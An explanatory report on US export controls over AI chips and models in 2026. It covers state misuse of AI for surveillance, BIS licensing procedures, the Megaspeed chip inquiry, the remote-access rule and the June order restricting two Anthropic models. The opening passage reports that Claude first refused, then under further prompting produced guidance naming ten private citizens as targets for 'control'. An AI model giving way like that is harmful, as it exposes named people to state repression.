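Lutnick's letter, as Reuters described it, raised neither subject, but some of the clearest evidence of routine government use concerns surveillance. Anthropic found a Chinese municipal cyber police unit using Claude to monitor online opinion, and a local state security bureau that had written its own manual on using AI. In a related case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Another operation compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures. Anthropic says one office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts.

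OpenAI has found similar uses of ChatGPT. Accounts linked to Chinese government entities asked it to help monitor social media on a large scale, according to IT Brew (2025). ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

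There are many propaganda cases, but few show much effect. Two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, produced posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described expert community, as reported in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Google said in May that none of the attempts it had seen had given influence campaigns a breakthrough capability.

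According to Anthropic, influence operations reached the most people when state media carried the material, for example on radio or television. In one case, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into daily material for a local radio station. Anthropic learned of the network from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and linked the user to an organisation that it believes the SVR controls. The station already had listeners, so Claude's contribution was to make large amounts of text easy to produce.

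Translating articles, summarising posts and drafting scripts do not require a frontier model, and open-weight Chinese models can do much of this work. Developers have good reason to close accounts over these abuses, but the abuses are a weak reason to restrict the most capable models in particular.

### Keeping the American lead

Officials have long described technology controls as a way to stay ahead. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain foundational technologies, such as advanced chips. Part of the worry about AI models is distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude and also used it to develop training infrastructure and research new model designs.

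Such help could shorten the American lead, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open-source and foreign models were only four to seven months behind the American frontier, according to CyberScoop. Michael Daniel said of export controls that "it's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years".

Restrictions can also damage the lead they are meant to protect. Rozenshtein warns that a control on model weights would shut out American developers' employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. They may include researchers needed to fix the weaknesses that worry the government, and over time such a rule would make it harder to recruit foreign talent.

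## Who decides in Washington, and what is the Commerce Department's part?

The president has final authority over who may buy American chips or use restricted American models, and the Commerce Department turns such decisions into binding rules. Other departments normally review what Commerce does, but there were two exceptions in 2026. In June, Commerce restricted two Anthropic models without a formal review by anyone else, and in November it issued a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written.

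### Inside Commerce

BIS has most of the department's power over AI. Its officials write the export rules, decide on licences, send is-informed letters and publish the Entity List, and its own agents investigate violations. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs it, is a political appointee who reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

BIS also has some control over technology coming into the country. Its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services can bar products linked to foreign adversaries, including China and Russia, from the American market. In 2024 it banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. If Washington wanted to keep American companies from using a Chinese AI service, this office would be an obvious choice to write the ban. Some in Congress think BIS uses these powers too little. Four committee chairmen wrote to BIS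 in October 2025 about high-risk sectors such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables, and at a hearing in July 2026 a Republican congressman asked Kessler why BIS had not acted, according to S&P Global (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, Lutnick changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and directed it towards national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and towards assessing foreign models as well as American ones. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. It cannot refuse a licence or order a company to withdraw a model, so its influence depends on whether officials with those powers listen to it.

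Commerce also promotes AI exports. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell allies and partners complete packages of chips, models and software. Companies selected for the programme get help with federal credit, support from American officials abroad and faster reviews of their export licences, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Commerce officials who promote exports can therefore speed up a company's review at the department's own licensing office.

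There is a reasonable case for having one department both promote and restrict exports. Somebody has to weigh lost sales against security, and officials who deal with exporters every day know what a restriction costs. But the same secretary is then responsible for both the sales and the decision to stop them. Lutnick was in this position in June 2026. Within a week of his letter to Anthropic, he was leading meetings at the G7 summit in France on how to expand access to advanced models, Axios reported. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the June order showed that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant" to those making decisions.

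### How a licence or a rule normally gets through

An American company that needs a licence to sell servers abroad applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, BIS has nine days to check the application and refer it to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If everyone agrees, BIS issues the decision.

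If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair comes from Commerce and decides after hearing the others. A department that still objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries. From there it can appeal to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president. Both the assistant secretaries and the cabinet members decide by majority, so the other departments can outvote Commerce. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, but certain steps, such as checking the buyer before BIS grants a licence, don't count toward the limit.

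The applicant has fewer options. BIS has to explain an intended refusal and allow 20 days for a reply. The company can then appeal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who heads BIS. ECRA exempts export control decisions from the main statute that companies use to sue federal agencies, which leaves only narrower grounds for going to court.

That exemption also lets BIS issue new rules quickly. Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before a rule takes effect. BIS usually shows a draft to the other departments, and the White House budget office reviews the more significant ones. BIS can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public is asked to comment. BIS filed the November 2026 rule on rented chips for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later.

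Additions to the Entity List follow a third procedure. The End-User Review Committee makes the decision, and its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Adding a company requires a majority vote, and removing one requires unanimity. Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS publishes the result.

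### Who else has a say

| Body | Power over exports of chips and models |
|---|---|
| State, Defense and Energy | Review licence applications and vote on the Entity List |
| Treasury | Runs financial sanctions and sometimes votes on the Entity List |
| National Security Council | Coordinates the departments on the president's behalf, but issues no licences |
| National Security Agency | Provides intelligence and expertise on hacking, as part of the Defense Department |
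| White House science office | Advises the president, and Commerce consults it on the export programme |
| Congress | Writes the statute, sets budgets and questions officials |

Formal powers explain only part of what happened in 2026. Treasury does not oversee AI testing, yet Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios. Bessent was already worried about what Mythos could do to banks. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was annoyed because he thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

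Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, so he represents one department in these disputes and also runs the body meant to coordinate the departments. In October Trump added an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Such a task force can advise and coordinate, but a company that wants an export licence still has to get it from BIS.

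Congress has been the least active, at least in writing law. It can take powers away from Commerce or require the department to use them, but it has mostly held hearings and sent letters. The June order led to one of the more informative hearings.

### The letter that nobody else reviewed

At a July 2026 hearing on his budget, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kessler about the letter to Anthropic. He said it had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global, he told them that is-informed letters do not always follow "the same kind of interagency process" as licences.

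Commerce needed no formal agreement from the State, Defense or Energy departments to require a licence for every foreigner's use of Fable. Yet if Anthropic had applied for a licence to let one Canadian bank use it, all three departments would normally have had the chance to review the application.

The obvious defence of skipping the usual review is speed. Officials can send a letter on the day they learn of a danger, and a review that takes weeks is no use if somebody is already exploiting a model. But the review also makes officials explain themselves to colleagues with other concerns. The State Department, for example, might have asked how allied governments would react to losing access overnight.

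Members also wanted to know who had judged the models dangerous. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, and he replied that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, CAISI. His answer does not establish what CAISI had found about the two models by June 12.

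Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules for all of them. Some Republicans were uneasy too. Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also pointed out that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing framework that Trump had set up in June, so companies may doubt that it is fully voluntary.

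### The Megaspeed inquiry

The case that most damaged Commerce's standing was about chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models. From June 2024 to February 2026, Megaspeed bought Nvidia-based equipment worth at least $4.8 billion, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). American officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China.

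Shipping advanced Nvidia chips into China without a licence is illegal, but until November 2026 it was mostly legal to rent out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers over the internet. Evidence that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips therefore does not prove that the company smuggled any. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges by December 1.

The official account comes from a joint statement of November 16 by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice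 Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The trade records continue for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Equipment containing Nvidia chips often comes from other server makers, so Nvidia did not necessarily break its own ban. But the records raise the question of how much a "no sell" list achieves.

Unnamed officials have given reporters a less flattering account of how Commerce handled the case. The main allegations are these:

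- In 2025, weeks after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, telephoned Kessler, someone at Commerce told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler.
- A separate order told them not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department.
- In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents on the case, saying that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them.
- Later that year Commerce paused its own work at the Justice Department's request.

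None of this proves interference. YAC News points out that the order of events does not show that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision. A senior official might have ordinary reasons to control contact with such an important company, and agencies often stop their own inquiries when prosecutors take over. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the agents declined to meet Teter, and after they forwarded his emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Nvidia says Teter called to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. But Commerce has not said who gave the instruction about contact, or why.

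Singapore's government also says it received "limited information or assistance" after asking Washington for help in September 2025, according to the Public Trust Tracker. The complaint is awkward for the bureau, which depends on foreign police to inspect data centres abroad.

The matter became a political scandal in November 2026. Catalini and Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after news of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of being a Chinese spy. Beijing denies that she was a spy.

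### The delay over the Entity List

The more serious charge against Lutnick is that he held up action his colleagues and the president had already agreed on. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios report that relies on six unnamed sources, says that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and again on November 5, but that each time nothing followed because Lutnick and Kessler resisted.

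By their account, Bessent, Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Lutnick in the Situation Room on November 5 and sided against him. They went to the Oval Office that afternoon, where Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who favoured the controls, and told the group to go ahead. Outside, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest of the account.

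On November 13, Bessent told CNBC that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). (War is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and USTR is the trade representative's office.) Three days later, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", but otherwise defended him.

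Bessent's explanation is incomplete. State, Defense and Treasury can all have seats on the committee that decides on the list, and three of five votes would have been enough. It is not clear whether anyone called for a vote. Perhaps nobody wanted to outvote a cabinet colleague who was close to the president, or perhaps controlling the agenda and the published rule gives the chair more power than the voting procedure suggests. In either case, Commerce could apparently block a measure for months just by doing nothing, and only a public scandal ended the delay.

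BIS finally listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on November 23. They now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not assert that any had taken place. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). By July, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already called the gap the longest since 2008.

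### Is BIS too weak, or unwilling?

BIS polices sales of American technology all over the world, but it had only around 500 employees in the mid-2020s. For 2027 it asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reported. One Nvidia customer bought equipment worth almost 40 times the existing budget.

More money would probably help BIS find cases like Megaspeed, since inspections abroad need people. It is less clear that money would have helped in the Megaspeed case itself, because BIS had identified the company by 2024 and inspected it by June 2025, and if Bessent is right, the later delay happened at the top of the department. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials similarly described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged failures to act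 on evidence of smuggling.

Commerce defends itself by citing its record in other cases. In the joint statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that under Trump prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, and that export control penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. These are real results, but they punish past violations. An Entity List entry stops future sales without waiting for a trial, and Commerce went more than a year without using that measure.

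Lawmakers from both parties want more information. Three Republican committee chairmen asked Huang on November 4 for a closed briefing, and he later agreed to an interview on December 1. The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Lutnick for records, due the same day, showing whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports these requests and a November 12 Senate letter urging Commerce to deal with smuggling, remote access and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The House Democrats are in the minority, so they cannot force Lutnick to produce the records.

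### Has Commerce lost its authority?

On November 15, two days after Bessent's interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese and other restricted companies. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies often take other departments' advice on a rule, but they very rarely announce that somebody else wrote it.

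The wording may have come from Treasury officials who wanted the credit, or from Commerce officials who wanted exporters to know whom to blame. Both explanations imply that Commerce did not control the content of the most important chip rule of the year. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, and given the timing, it is hard to think of another reason for taking the drafting away from BIS.

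Bessent still speaks about chip policy as if it were Treasury's responsibility. On November 20 he said no further restrictions on selling older Nvidia chips to China were needed, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He and Lutnick seem to agree about those chips, so Bessent does not want tighter controls than Lutnick in every case.

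Commerce has kept its legal powers. The November rule and the Megaspeed listing eight days later are binding because BIS issued them under ECRA. Lutnick has lost influence, but his standing can change quickly. He had earlier been out of favour, but in June, after the Anthropic letter, a senior official told Axios that he was "doing a great job". Trump can also bypass everyone. On November 20 he told reporters that he would impose "tremendous penalties" on companies that put data centres in other countries, and said he had not yet briefed his own officials.

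BIS also still makes the routine decisions, which may matter more to companies than who drafted the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence from BIS under the new rule.

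## How have Commerce's rules covered model weights and rented chips?

The November 2026 rule on rented chips is the latest in a series that BIS began in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. BIS wanted to stop foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling. A year later it extended the chip controls to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, to Macau, and to companies headquartered in any of these places, wherever they operate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2025 Trump decided to loosen the controls by allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under the January 2026 rule that followed, BIS considers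 these sales case by case. A US laboratory must test samples first, and shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped to American customers. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The early rules covered chips but not AI models. BIS added models in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last full week, with a rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS reasoned that training a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips and produces a file of weights. The weights are the hardest part of a model to replace, because outsiders can often find its architecture in published papers or work it out themselves. BIS concluded that it could control the spread of the best models by licensing exports of both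 chips and weights.

BIS also argued that any export adds some risk of theft, even one to an ally with good controls. It therefore required a licence to send either item to anyone abroad, but made large exceptions for friendly countries.

BIS created a code for the weights, ECCN 4E091, which classified them as computer technology. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, for years the standard chip for training, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 30,000 of these chips would need a little over three months to reach the threshold. BIS expected the largest training runs to keep growing several-fold each year, so a fixed threshold would have covered more models over time.

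Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. Those closed models were exempt because a foreign buyer who was refused a licence could download a better open-weight model instead. A strong open-weight release from a Chinese company such as DeepSeek could therefore have freed some American closed models from the licence requirement.

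### One model, three customers

Suppose that a developer in California had trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, that no open-weight model matched it, and that companies in Tokyo, Bangalore and Shanghai each wanted a copy of the weights.

The rule listed Japan as one of 18 allied countries. A Japanese company that met BIS's conditions could have received the weights under a licence exception, without an application. The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as on its address, so the Tokyo office of a Chinese company would not have qualified.

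India, like most countries, was neither on the list of allies nor under an arms embargo. The developer would have had to apply for a licence. BIS would then have considered how sensitive India was as a destination, how capable the model was, and what security measures the Indian company had agreed to.

The Shanghai company would also have needed a licence, with almost no chance of getting one. BIS said it aimed to reduce the risk that China, Russia and the other embargoed countries would obtain the most advanced models.

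The entry covered the model's weights but not its answers, so none of the three needed a licence under it to send prompts to the same model over the internet. If the developer was Anthropic or OpenAI, its own policy would still have barred the Shanghai company from using the model.

The rule treated chips similarly, with more options for the countries in the middle. American and allied companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe, though the rule limited where they could put their computing power. An Indian company could apply for an authorisation covering particular locations. The rule also made an exception for small orders. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) puts the limit at 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year for each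 recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

### Why BIS never enforced it

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would withdraw it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS promised a replacement "in the future".

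Some observers had expected Trump to keep the rule. It did a lot to steer foreign buyers towards American technology, and arguably redirected chip sales more than it limited them. But many American companies strongly opposed the new restrictions and the way BIS had made them, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. Allied and partner governments also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Governments outside the group of 18 had an understandable reason to object, since the rule publicly listed America's closer friends and left them out.

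BIS announced its decision in May 2025 but did not change the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused some confusion. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still included instructions for applicants on calculating a country's allocation of computing power under a system that BIS was not applying.

A more serious problem concerned the licence that sellers had needed since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the same section as its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, sellers could reasonably ask whether the older one still applied.

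A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026) reported this as the end of a gap that had let Chinese firms buy Nvidia chips abroad, but on BIS's account there had never been a gap. Both descriptions may be fair, since a rule doesn't much restrain sellers who believe it is suspended. BIS seems to have recognised the problem, because it let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

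The November 2026 rule finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts: a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of a provision under which BIS can control certain chips made abroad with American technology.

### When renting out a chip needs a licence

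In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The new rule narrows the 2009 position considerably but does not entirely reverse it, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

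BIS did this by regulating the supply of the chip instead of the rental. Under a new section of the regulations, § 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. The section also covers servers containing the chips and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, a component that BIS controls separately.

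In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out can be treated as knowing. BIS expects chip sellers and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes looking for direct and indirect Chinese or Russian ownership. A seller that asks sensible questions and gets false answers has a good defence, but one that ships thousands of chips to a new company with no obvious customers probably does not.

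The knowledge test applies at the time of each transaction, and a change of use can count as a new transaction. Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later rents most of them to a company from Shenzhen. The seller has done nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect the rental. The operator needs a licence for the change, as would anyone else who had since acquired the chips.

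Foreign companies can't avoid the rule by building the chips into their own equipment. American export rules normally exempt an item made abroad if only a small part of its value is American. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply under § 744.24, so a server assembled in Taiwan around an American chip is treated the same way as the chip.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

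A volume of computing power is "significant" if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. TPP, BIS's measure of what a chip can do, is the number of operations the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia gives the H100's top speed as about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

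The aggregate figure is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer passes the 12,000,000 threshold with roughly 760 of them, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. The faster Nvidia B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would be enough.

| Amount of computing power | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 760 |
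| Small-order exception in the Diffusion Rule, per recipient per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Cluster that reaches 10^26 operations in about three months | 475,000,000 | 30,000 |

By this measure the November threshold is low. A developer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, again assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, so nobody would train a frontier model that way. But 760 chips are enough to adapt an existing model or run one for many users, and BIS is concerned with running models as well as training them. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster out of many small rentals. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence" or SI where it used to write AI.)

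BIS has addressed part of that problem by counting data centres together if they are "linked", meaning networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A Chinese developer that rented 700 chips in each of ten places and joined them for one training run would probably exceed the threshold. It might stay below the threshold by using the ten sites for separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions or generating training data. The rule is likely to be weaker against these jobs because they need much less coordination than training does.

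It is also unclear whether an operator should count its customers separately or together. BIS's explanation of the rule sometimes refers to access for "an entity" and sometimes to access for "companies". If the operator in Johor rented 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, each firm would have about 6.3 million TPP, and the two together would have 12.7 million. A cautious operator would use the combined figure. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, and suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they provide to these customers separate from the rest.

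### Existing customers and exempt uses

Data centres that were already over the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, ending on February 17, 2027. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like a threat to cut off their supply of new chips than to fine them for past rentals, though BIS may intend both. Nvidia's next generation of chips matters a great deal to a growing data centre, so the threat is serious even for an operator with no assets in the United States.

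BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, without a presumption of denial, so some large rentals to Chinese companies may continue with its approval.

The section does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or choose videos on a social network. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Large Chinese internet companies run these systems on a huge scale, so the exemption could cover a lot of chips. But the same chips can train a language model, and a data centre operator usually can't see exactly what a customer is computing. The exemption will probably depend heavily on what customers promise in their contracts.

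### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule covers where chips are sent, regardless of who uses them. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The secretary of commerce can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

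Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each wanted 5,000 chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier would need a licence for the destination. Microsoft would still be subject to § 744.24 if it rented enough of its chips to Chinese firms.

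BIS also tightened its rules on companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. It already presumed that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled data centre chip, unless the factory could show otherwise. Factories and packaging firms now have fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country that faces a licence requirement. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and says they could face import restrictions or a lower status under export rules, among other consequences.

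### Are Russian customers treated the same way?

Section 744.24 treats Russian companies the same way as Chinese ones because Russia is in Country Group D:5. A Moscow company that rents 1,000 H100s in Kazakhstan is therefore covered just as a Beijing company would be, with the same threshold and the same 90-day deadline for existing services. The test depends on a company's headquarters and parent, so it would not cover a firm that Russian emigrants had founded and based in Armenia, unless the firm was renting on behalf of someone in Russia.

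Outside that section, the rules treat China and Russia differently. The January 2026 relaxation for the H200 covers sales to China and Macau, but not to Russia. According to BIS, the rule also requires a Chinese buyer's supplier to identify remote users from certain other countries, including Russia. Treasury's sanctions may also bar American companies from providing some of the services that come with a rental. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could in principle license a large rental to a Russian company, but it is hard to see why it would.

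### Controls on computing, but not on weights

With ECCN 4E091 gone, model weights no longer have an entry of their own on the control list. Chips abroad, on the other hand, are now controlled partly by who rents them. For a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List, the position in December 2026 is roughly as follows:

| What the company wants | Is a licence required? | BIS's review policy |
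|---|---|---|
| H200 chips shipped from the United States to China | Yes | Case by case, with conditions |
| H200 chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| 1,000 H200s to rent in Malaysia | Yes, for the supplier or the data centre | Case by case |
| 500 H200s to rent in Malaysia | Not under § 744.24 | None |
| The weights of a closed American model | No specific requirement | None |

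BIS added these rules at different times to deal with different problems, and nobody seems to have compared the results, some of which are odd. The same company may have a better chance of getting a chip in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, where it may find it easier to rent the chip than to buy it. A data centre in Virginia appears to fall outside § 744.24, because a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, and the section covers transfers only within a foreign country.

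The last row needs qualifying because BIS can still restrict weights sent to a company on the Entity List or to a military-intelligence end user. It can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. If weights count as technology or software under the regulations, they would normally be EAR99 and rarely need a licence, unless another entry covered them.

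American developers of closed models have no commercial reason to give their weights to a Chinese rival, and a licence requirement would not stop a thief, so losing the requirement may matter little in those cases. It may matter more for weights that American companies store abroad to serve foreign customers. BIS wrote in 2025 that American developers might need to do this. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed it only under strict security conditions, and the November rule did not replace those conditions.

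If a Chinese developer trains a model on 700 rented chips in Thailand and sends the weights home, § 744.24 does not stop it either. The section also does not stop a Thai company from using 5,000 chips to run a Chinese open-weight model for its own customers, because it applies based on who receives the computing power, regardless of whose model is running.

### Supporters and critics

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule on the day BIS released it. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI. The title slightly overstates the change, because smaller rentals remain legal and BIS can approve larger ones. But large Chinese developers now need permission to rent chips in bulk, which they had been able to do even when they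 could not buy them.

In 2025 Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that China could otherwise reach American technology "through the cloud". The House has passed the bill. If it became law, BIS would have less need to tie a rental to an earlier movement of a chip or a change in its use.

The criticism so far is mostly about how BIS made the rule and how companies must follow it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rushed, 132-page rule issued without the usual notice and comment. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that, in the fellow's experience, other departments' authorship of the rule was unprecedented. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, when the rule will have been in force for two months.

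Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on export controls, expects major implications for a broad set of industries and had not anticipated all of the changes. The firm objects most sharply to what BIS claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, calling those claims "contestable". Operators that relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 thought they were acting legally. If BIS now takes a different view of some of those projects, getting a licence by February may not protect the operators from an investigation into what they did before.

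## How did Commerce take Anthropic's models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company in a letter to let any foreign person use either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Lutnick let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The two sides mostly agree on these dates but disagree about how dangerous the models were and who was to blame.

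### The release and the warning

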